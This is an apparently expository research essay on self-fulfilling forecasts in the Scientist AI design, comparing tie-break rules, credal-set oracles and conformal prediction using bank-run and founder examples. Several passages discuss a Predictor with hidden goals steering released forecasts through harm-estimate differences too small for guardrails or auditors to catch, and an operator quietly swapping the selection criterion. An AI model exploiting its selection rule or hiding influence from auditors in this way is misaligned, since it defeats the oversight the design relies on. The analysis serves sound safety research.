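A tie-break that prefers less harm can push events a long way. Suppose the designers of the random-walk system list reaching position 10 as harmful. At each turn, announcing 1/4 makes this least likely, so the system always announces 1/4. The walker then moves left by half a step per turn on average, and after 100 turns it is at about −50. The designers only wanted to keep the walker away from position 10, but their rule sends it further and further left while the forecasts remain accurate.

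Fornasiere and colleagues suggested a different tie-break in the programme's overview, a few months before the safety case. They said the choice could be blind to consequences, for example by picking the prediction that "commits the least about the future". One way to apply this to a yes-or-no question is to choose the forecast closest to even odds. The two rules give these results:

| Tie-break | Bank run | Random walk |
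|---|---|---|
| Least predicted harm | 0.1, so a run is unlikely | 1/4 every turn, so the walker drifts left |
| Closest to even odds | 0.6, so a run is more likely than not | 1/2 every turn, so the walker has no drift |

The blind rule works well for the walk because even odds happen to be a neutral choice there. For the bank, it selects the repelling forecast because it doesn't take consequences into account, and this makes a run much more likely than it is under the harm rule.

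The harm rule protects depositors only if the designers have listed bank runs as harmful. Bengio and colleagues' examples of harmful events are much larger, such as an AI system escaping human oversight or one actor gaining too many resources. Choosing between forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 for one bank would barely change the chance of an escape. The rule would then choose whichever forecast had the slightly lower estimated chance of harm, and the difference might be only error.

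A tiny difference could also push many answers the same way. Suppose the list of harms includes an extreme concentration of wealth, and the Predictor estimates that each successful start-up raises the probability of this harm by one in a billion. Heitzig's founder, and every other founder in the same position, would hear 0.1 instead of 0.9, and most would fail. The designers could tell the Scaffold to ignore differences below a certain size, but they would need another rule to break the resulting ties.

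### Harm estimates from the same Predictor

The Predictor supplies both the list of candidates and the estimates of how harmful each would be. If the harm is a bank run, a separate harm estimate adds nothing, because a self-fulfilling forecast of 0.1 already gives a 10% chance of harm. But if the harm might follow from a run, as job losses might, the Predictor has to estimate it separately. A bias in those estimates could then determine the outcome, even though auditors had approved the rule.

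Auditors can check that the Scaffold compared two numbers and chose the smaller one, but they can't check the estimate for the rejected forecast, because the system never released that forecast. *AI Safety* (2026), a paper that proposes a wider system of safeguards around Scientist AI, recommends supplementing the Predictor with different and partly independent controls. If a separate model also estimated the harm, an error in one network would be less likely to determine which forecast is released, though the designers would still decide what counted as harm.

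### Whether the safety theorem covers the tie-break

The paper's main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one whose guarded releases raise the chance of a listed harm by more than an agreed amount. Suppose we group all possible Predictors by their training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C the most by which training can multiply that share. The probability is then at most C × R.

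Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their illustration, a chatbot gradually harms 100 users, which requires the Predictor to misjudge 100 critical moments per user. If 1% of Predictors made each error and the errors were independent, only one Predictor in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000 errors. This example is only meant to give a sense of scale, since the theorem doesn't assume independence. They expect C to be small because nothing in the training rewards harmful outcomes.

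Steering one bank takes much less, because a single small error is enough to cause the wrong choice when the harm estimates for 0.1 and 0.9 are close. In LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the safety case rests on assumptions and addresses hidden goals in the Predictor, not deliberate misuse or one-off honest mistakes.

The theorem also doesn't cover the tie-break as the paper defines it. Bengio and colleagues define the harm of releasing a forecast using the solution of the equation that the Scaffold has chosen. But the guarded system in the theorem releases either the Predictor's plain answer to the question or nothing. LawZero describes the same order of steps, in which the Scaffold gets the Predictor's answer and then checks whether releasing it would be harmful.

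The plain answer need not be self-fulfilling. The question doesn't specify what the system will release, so the Predictor has to average over the possibilities. If it considered every forecast from 0 to 1 equally likely, its answer for the bank would be about 0.489. Releasing that number would make the true chance of a run 0.462. This system never has to choose among self-fulfilling forecasts, but its forecast is inaccurate.

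The two definitions can agree if the Predictor has learned how the Scaffold chooses. Suppose its records show that the newspaper always prints the least harmful self-fulfilling forecast. The Predictor then predicts that the newspaper will print 0.1, and its plain answer is also 0.1. If the records showed that the newspaper always prints the most harmful one, the plain answer would be 0.9, so the designers' rule determines the answer in both cases.

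Bengio and colleagues could easily close this gap in the mathematics by including the tie-break in the guarded system. They could prove the same inequality, because the proof works for any set of Predictors one chooses to call dangerous. But they would need new reasons to believe that R is small, because a Predictor could influence a tie-break through differences too small to trigger the guardrail. Their existing assumption that the guarded system would be safe with a perfect Predictor would also have to cover the tie-break.

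### Is an audited choice enough?

Bengio and colleagues argue that goals in a Scaffold are safer than goals in a network, because people can read and change the code. They think the effect of forecasts on events is a reason to be careful about what the Scaffold releases, but doesn't by itself give the Predictor a goal. They see no conflict between a Predictor with no preferences and a Scaffold that openly prefers the safer of several consistent answers.

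They also argue that the definition of harm doesn't have to be perfect or withstand strong optimisation, because the training doesn't use it as a goal. It affects only the guardrail and the analysis of the system. In their view, a definition that could withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI with human interests.

This argument is weaker for a tie-break, which does optimise by picking the candidate with the least predicted harm. With three candidates and one bank, this puts little optimisation pressure on the definition of harm. But in the random walk, making the same choice at every turn carries the walker steadily further from where it would have been. A newspaper that used the rule for thousands of banks would have a similar cumulative effect on the banking system.

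Heitzig raises a different concern, that a capable system could learn to exploit whatever rule selects its answer. Moving the rule into the Scaffold makes it harder to exploit, but the rule still depends on the Predictor's estimates. Heitzig proposes replacing the harm criterion with a fixed mathematical rule that reports a set of probabilities.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique of the programme's 2025 papers, argues that those papers' assurance about goals covers only a predictor without a scaffold. Keeping the predictor that way is a "governance commitment", which no theorem about training can enforce. The 2026 paper partly answers this by making the Scaffold part of the design, but the criteria stay audited only if whoever runs the system keeps to that requirement. An operator could replace "least predicted harm" with "most profit for our clients", and the Scaffold would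 still release accurate forecasts. The change wouldn't show in the forecasting record, but anyone allowed to read the code could find it much more easily than a preference hidden in a network's weights.

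## Reporting a set of probabilities instead of one number

An audited tie-break still selects one self-fulfilling forecast and discards the rest. Heitzig instead proposes an oracle that reports a credal set, which is a set of probabilities rather than a single number. Heitzig would replace the audited criteria in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* with a mathematical rule, fixed in advance, that determines the set. The oracle would still forecast what happens after people read its answer and respond to it, because Heitzig thinks a forecast that ignores its readers describes the wrong world.

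### The obvious sets fail

In Heitzig's example, an oracle could tell a founder that her chance of success is 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, and whichever number it gave would come true. The simplest set to report contains all three. But the founder and her investors may respond differently to the list than to any single number. In Heitzig's numerical version, they react to the midpoint of the range. A wide range also unsettles them, which pulls the chance of success towards 0.4, its value when the oracle says nothing. If they hear "0.1, 0.8 or 0.9", the chance becomes about 0.41, which isn't on the list, so the list is wrong.

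A natural fix is to require that the true probability after the announcement be one of the announced values. If the oracle announces the set C and the true probability is then f(C), this means f(C) must belong to C. This requirement has three weaknesses.

First, it doesn't single out an answer. The set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9 both pass. Neither contains a smaller set that passes, and the two don't overlap, so the oracle would still have to choose between them.

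Second, the set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 always passes, and it tells the founder nothing.

Third, the requirement covers only people who respond to the whole set. Suppose the oracle announces 0.1, 0.41 and 0.9. If people respond to the whole set, the chance becomes 0.41, which is in the set, so the requirement is met. But an investor may reasonably settle on the middle value, and if everyone does, the chance becomes 0.32, which isn't in the set.

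### A set that stays right however people read it

Heitzig therefore uses a stricter condition, *strong self-consistency*. The set must equal the collection of all results that people could bring about by adopting some part of it and acting on that part:

C = { f(C′) : C′ is any part of C }.

The parts include the whole set, each single value in it, every combination in between, and the empty part, which contains no values. An empty answer results in the baseline, so every strongly self-consistent set contains the baseline.

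Under this condition, whatever part of the answer people adopt, the resulting probability is in the answer, so their choice can't make the answer wrong. Every value in the answer must also result from adopting some part of it, so the oracle can't add values that no choice would bring about.

The founder's baseline is 0.4, so 0.1 alone and 0.9 alone no longer qualify as strongly self-consistent sets. If a forecast has no effect on the event, the only strongly self-consistent set contains just the ordinary forecast.

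### Why there is a smallest one

Several sets may still satisfy the condition, so Heitzig has the oracle report the smallest. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest one exists as long as the rule that turns one set into another never gives a smaller output for a larger input. Here the rule turns a set into the collection of results of all its parts. Adding values to a set adds parts and removes none, so the rule meets this requirement.

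A set of probabilities is "sealed" if no reading of it leads to a result outside it. The whole scale from 0 to 1 is sealed, so at least one sealed set exists. Any reading of the overlap of sealed sets, however many there are, is also a reading of each set. Its result therefore lies in all of them, which means the overlap is sealed too. The overlap isn't empty, because every sealed set contains the baseline. The overlap of all sealed sets is therefore the smallest sealed set.

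Finally, this smallest set contains no idle values, meaning values that no reading produces. If it did, we could delete them all. Every part of the remaining set would also be a part of the original, so its result would be among the values we kept. The remaining set would then be a smaller sealed set, which is impossible.

The argument works without continuity, which the 1954 theorem about single forecasts required. Suppose an event is certain after a forecast of 0.5 or less and impossible after a higher one, so that no single forecast is accurate. If the baseline is 1 and people respond to the midpoint of a set, the smallest answer is the set containing 0 and 1. That answer is correct, but people learn from it only that the event will be either certain or impossible.

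*When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?* (Caprio, Chau and Muandet, 2025) studies rules that update one credal set into another. It proves that, under mild conditions, a continuous rule leaves at least one set unchanged. Continuity does not guarantee that there is only one such set, and if there were several, an oracle would have to choose among them.

### Building the founder's answer

The oracle can build the smallest set by starting from the baseline, the empty answer, which leads to 0.40. The set {0.40} has two subsets, the empty set and {0.40} itself, and reporting them leads to 0.40 and 0.31. The set {0.40, 0.31} has four subsets, two of which are new. Reporting {0.31} leads to 0.23, and reporting {0.40, 0.31} leads to 0.27. The next round could add as many as 12 more numbers, and the one after that could bring the total to 65,536.

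The numbers fall towards 0.1 without reaching it. A set of these numbers alone would omit the forecast that repeated re-forecasting approaches, so Heitzig adds all such limits. If reactions are continuous, the result is the smallest strongly self-consistent set of this kind.

Heitzig calculated the smallest set on a fine grid. It covers everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus separate points such as 0.27, 0.31 and 0.40. It contains neither 0.8 nor 0.9. The construction starts at 0.4, below the repelling fixed point of 0.8, and no interpretation of the numbers collected so far takes it above 0.8.

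For people who want to keep the optimistic answers, Heitzig offers an even-handed variant, the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every self-fulfilling single forecast. For the founder, this set contains every probability from 0.10 to 0.90.

### Ranges, and the bank run

Scattered points are awkward to report and to compute, so Heitzig suggests allowing only unbroken ranges for ordinary questions about a probability. The smallest such answer for the founder is 0.10 to 0.40. Heitzig also proves a theorem that makes these ranges easy to find. It requires that

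- reactions are continuous,
- the reaction to a range falls between the reactions to its two ends announced alone, and
- a higher single forecast never lowers the probability of the event.

Under these conditions, the smallest self-consistent range runs from the baseline to the fixed point where repeated re-forecasting from that baseline would settle. Suppose the newspaper's baseline for a bank run is 0.3. Announcing 0.3 would make the probability 0.246, so the range must extend down to 0.246. Announcing 0.246 would make it 0.195, and so on down to the fixed point at 0.1, where the range stops growing.

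Oesterheld and colleagues specify depositors' reactions only to single numbers, so the second condition is an extra assumption about the bank. The third condition fails only for forecasts below 0.01, which doesn't matter here. The table applies the theorem to several baselines, and its last column gives the range in which the chance of a run must lie after publication.

| Baseline | Reported range | Chance of a run after publication |
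|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.25 |
| 0.59 | 0.10 to 0.59 | 0.10 to 0.59 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 only | 0.60 |
| 0.61 | 0.61 to 0.90 | 0.61 to 0.90 |
| 0.65 | 0.65 to 0.90 | 0.66 to 0.90 |

With a baseline of 0.30, publication leaves about 15 percentage points open, compared with the 80 points between forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9. However, the reported range changes abruptly around a baseline of 0.60. Banks with baselines of 0.59 and 0.61 are nearly identical, but their reported ranges don't overlap. The even-handed variant avoids this jump by reporting 0.10 to 0.90 for every baseline in the table, which would be little help to a depositor.

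The method also loses precision on questions that have only one self-fulfilling prediction. If f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p and the baseline is 0.3, the only accurate single forecast is 0.4. The smallest range the method can report is 0.30 to 0.40, because the range must include the baseline.

Heitzig defends leaving out the distant fixed points because someone who starts at the baseline and updates honestly would never reach them. Reporting the range from the baseline to the nearest attracting fixed point instead can miss the true chance. For a bank with a baseline of 0.55, that range would be 0.55 to 0.90, but depositors who settled on 0.55 would make the true chance 0.538, and re-forecasting would carry them towards 0.1. Choosing the nearest point would also bring back an outside criterion of the kind Heitzig wants to remove.

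### What somebody still chooses

Once the designers have settled the rule's terms, a perfect oracle has nothing left to choose. The rule also treats the two outcomes alike, so, unlike under the exponential scoring rule, it doesn't matter whether the designers call a run or the bank's survival "the event". But the designers have to make several decisions before the rule applies, and some of them affect the outcome.

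One choice for the designers is whether the oracle reports the smallest set or the even-handed one. In Heitzig's model of the founder, the smallest set lowers her chance of success to about 0.22, while the even-handed set leaves it at about 0.41. This 19-point difference is much smaller than the 80 points between forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9, but her chance would be nearly twice as high if she asked no oracle as if she asked one that reports the smallest set. Heitzig calls this a choice between brevity and even-handedness and leaves open which is right.

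Designers also decide which sets the oracle may report. Allowing only unbroken ranges doesn't change the founder's prospects, because it just fills the gaps between the scattered points and she responds only to the two ends. A coarser family of sets can have a much larger effect. To make the computation finish, Heitzig restricts answers to a finite family of shapes and rounds outwards to the next permitted one. If a newspaper permits only multiples of one eighth as the ends of a range, a baseline of 0.59 is first rounded out to the range 0.5 to 0.625. That range extends past the repelling point at 0.6, so it grows in both directions until it covers 0 to 1. Ends at whole percentages would give 0.10 to 0.59, as in the table.

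Heitzig proves that the rounded answer always contains the exact one and is nearly self-consistent, but it can still grow in this way. For questions with three outcomes, where an answer is a region of a triangle, Heitzig tried a very simple family of regions, smaller copies of the triangle. With randomly drawn linear reactions, the typical answer covered about a fifth of the triangle, and some covered nearly all of it.

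The baseline matters more than either of these decisions, and someone has to decide what it means. Formally, it is the reaction to an empty answer, which depends on what the newspaper prints in place of a forecast, as with a counterfactual oracle. Heitzig lists the role of the baseline among the open questions. Even if people agree on its meaning, the oracle still has to estimate it. A forecaster would need records of nearly ten thousand comparable banks with no published forecast to tell reliably whether a baseline of about 0.59 is below 0.6.

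### Reactions to answers that nobody gave

The oracle also needs to know how people would react to every part of every candidate set, even though it announces only one set. Heitzig acknowledges that these reactions are far outside anything anyone will have observed.

In Heitzig's sketch of a working system, a neural network estimates the probability that would result from publishing each possible answer. A separate algorithm computes the set from these estimates, and the newspaper prints only the set. The system stores the unpublished estimate for the printed set and, once the outcome is known, uses the logarithmic score of that estimate to train the network. This avoids having to score a set, for which nobody has a satisfactory proper scoring rule.

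The arrangement leaves the other estimates unchecked. Suppose the baseline is 0.3 but the network estimates it as 0.61. The newspaper prints a range of 0.61 to 0.90, and the chance of a run rises to somewhere in that range. The printed range is correct, and the network may predict the result exactly, but no one could tell from the record that an accurate estimate of the baseline would have led to a range of 0.10 to 0.30.

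This training doesn't directly reward the network for misstating the baseline, but it doesn't correct a mistake either. The newspaper could find such a mistake by withholding some answers at random, as a counterfactual oracle does, but it still couldn't check reactions to ranges it never printed.

Even a perfect estimate of the baseline wouldn't make the outcome safe. If the baseline is 0.65, the oracle reports a range of 0.65 to 0.90, and however depositors read it, they make a run more likely than it was before. An oracle that broke ties by minimising harm would have reported 0.1. The set rule removes the system's dangerous freedom to choose among predictions, but it also stops the system from choosing one that would calm depositors.

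### Readers have to act on the range

Depositors who hear "0.10 to 0.59" must still decide whether to withdraw their money. If they all settle on the lower end, the chance of a run becomes 0.10, and if they all settle on the upper end, it becomes 0.588. Strong self-consistency makes the reported range correct in both cases but doesn't influence which one happens. An editor could push readers towards one end without misquoting the oracle, by choosing the headline "Risk of a run as low as 10%" or "Risk of a run may be 59%".

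A range may also affect people in ways that neither of its ends would alone. In the large laboratory bank runs, players who were unsure of one another mostly withdrew. Suppose a range of 0.10 to 0.30 alarmed depositors more than a single prediction of 0.30 would, and the chance of a run rose to 0.35. The interval theorem would no longer apply, and the rule would have to widen the range to include 0.35. The laboratory studies of bank runs used single messages, so new experiments would have to test whether people respond to ranges as the theorem requires.

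Heitzig asks whether the choice of the rule itself might still allow some steering, and calls this "the central safety question" that the construction raises. In the founder's case it seems to, since the two versions of the rule give her different prospects. But the designers could publish their version before anyone asked a question and apply it to every founder and every bank. Aiming at a particular outcome would then be much harder than with a new choice for each forecast.

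### When people react one-for-one or more strongly

Heitzig proves that the oracle reports the whole scale, from 0 to 1, only if no narrower set is strongly self-consistent. This happens on fairly ordinary questions, such as whether there will be a jam on the bypass, where a forecast of p makes the probability of a jam f(p) = 1 − 1.5p, or 0 once p passes two thirds. If the baseline is 0.5 and drivers who hear a range react somewhere between their reactions to its two ends, the smallest range grows from 0.5 alone to 0.25–0.5, then 0.25–0.625, then 0.06–0.625, and after three more rounds it covers the whole scale. The question has exactly one accurate forecast, 0.4, but an oracle that follows the rule can't report anything useful about it.

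If drivers reacted less strongly, with f(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p, the range would stop at 0.50 to 0.55.

Sets of outcomes run into a limit at the same strength of reaction. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) studies conformal prediction, a method that uses past cases to produce a set of outcomes with a guaranteed success rate. A 90% set for the bank might be "run", "no run" or "either", which is always right but useless. The paper looks for sets that keep their guarantee once a model has settled at a performatively stable point. Whether this is possible depends on L, a measure of how strongly the model influences its own data. For a yes-or-no forecast, L is again the steepest slope of f.

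If L can be 1 or more, no method that learns from a limited number of cases can guarantee sets that are both valid and informative. The proof compares two worlds. In the first, the true chance of a run is slightly above the forecast until the forecast gets close to 1. In the second, it is slightly below the forecast until the forecast gets close to 0. The only stable forecast is nearly 1 in the first world, so the valid set there is "run", and nearly 0 in the second, so the valid set there is "no run".

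If the hair is one hundredth of a percentage point, then after forecasts in the middle of the scale, a thousand banks in the first world would have, on average, only 0.2 more runs than a thousand in the second. A forecaster can't tell the worlds apart, so the only safe answer is "either". Collecting more data doesn't remove the problem, because a smaller hair would be undetectable in the larger sample too.

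This doesn't contradict Perdomo's proof that a randomising forecaster can be accurate however people react. Mahrous and Di Pietro point out that a forecaster's probabilities can match the observed frequencies without ruling out any outcome. For example, a forecast of 50% for everybody might do this.

This also doesn't contradict Heitzig's theorem, which assumes that people's reactions are known. In the same two worlds, with a baseline of 0.3, Heitzig's rule would report a range from 0.3 up to nearly 1 in one and from 0.3 down to nearly 0 in the other. Each range is informative and correct in its own world. But an oracle that had learned its readers' reactions from a thousand cases could do little better than guess which range to report, and if it combined the two to be safe, the result would again cover almost the whole scale.

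The limit concerns the worst case, so it doesn't prevent a forecaster from learning the reactions to a particular bank. Between 0.1 and 0.6, the bank's curve is up to 5.4 points below the diagonal, and a forecaster could detect a gap of that size with a few hundred comparable cases at a well-chosen forecast. Between 0.6 and 0.9, where the gap is at most 2.2 points, a forecaster would need a few thousand.

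When L is below 1, Mahrous and Di Pietro show that informative guarantees are possible but need about 1/(1 − L)² times as much data, which is four times as much at L = 0.5 and a hundred times at L = 0.9. They also tested their method on real credit records with simulated attempts by borrowers to improve their scores. As the manipulation grew stronger, a standard method calibrated on the old records fell well short of its 90% target. A version that retrained until it was nearly stable, then calibrated on fresh data, stayed close to 90% by giving wider ranges.

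For environments above the limit, they recommend weakening the feedback instead of collecting more data. A newspaper might publish its forecast alongside the bank's accounts so that depositors rely on the forecast less. If depositors' reactions stayed below one-for-one at every forecast, only one forecast would be accurate, and the newspaper could print it without having to choose among several.
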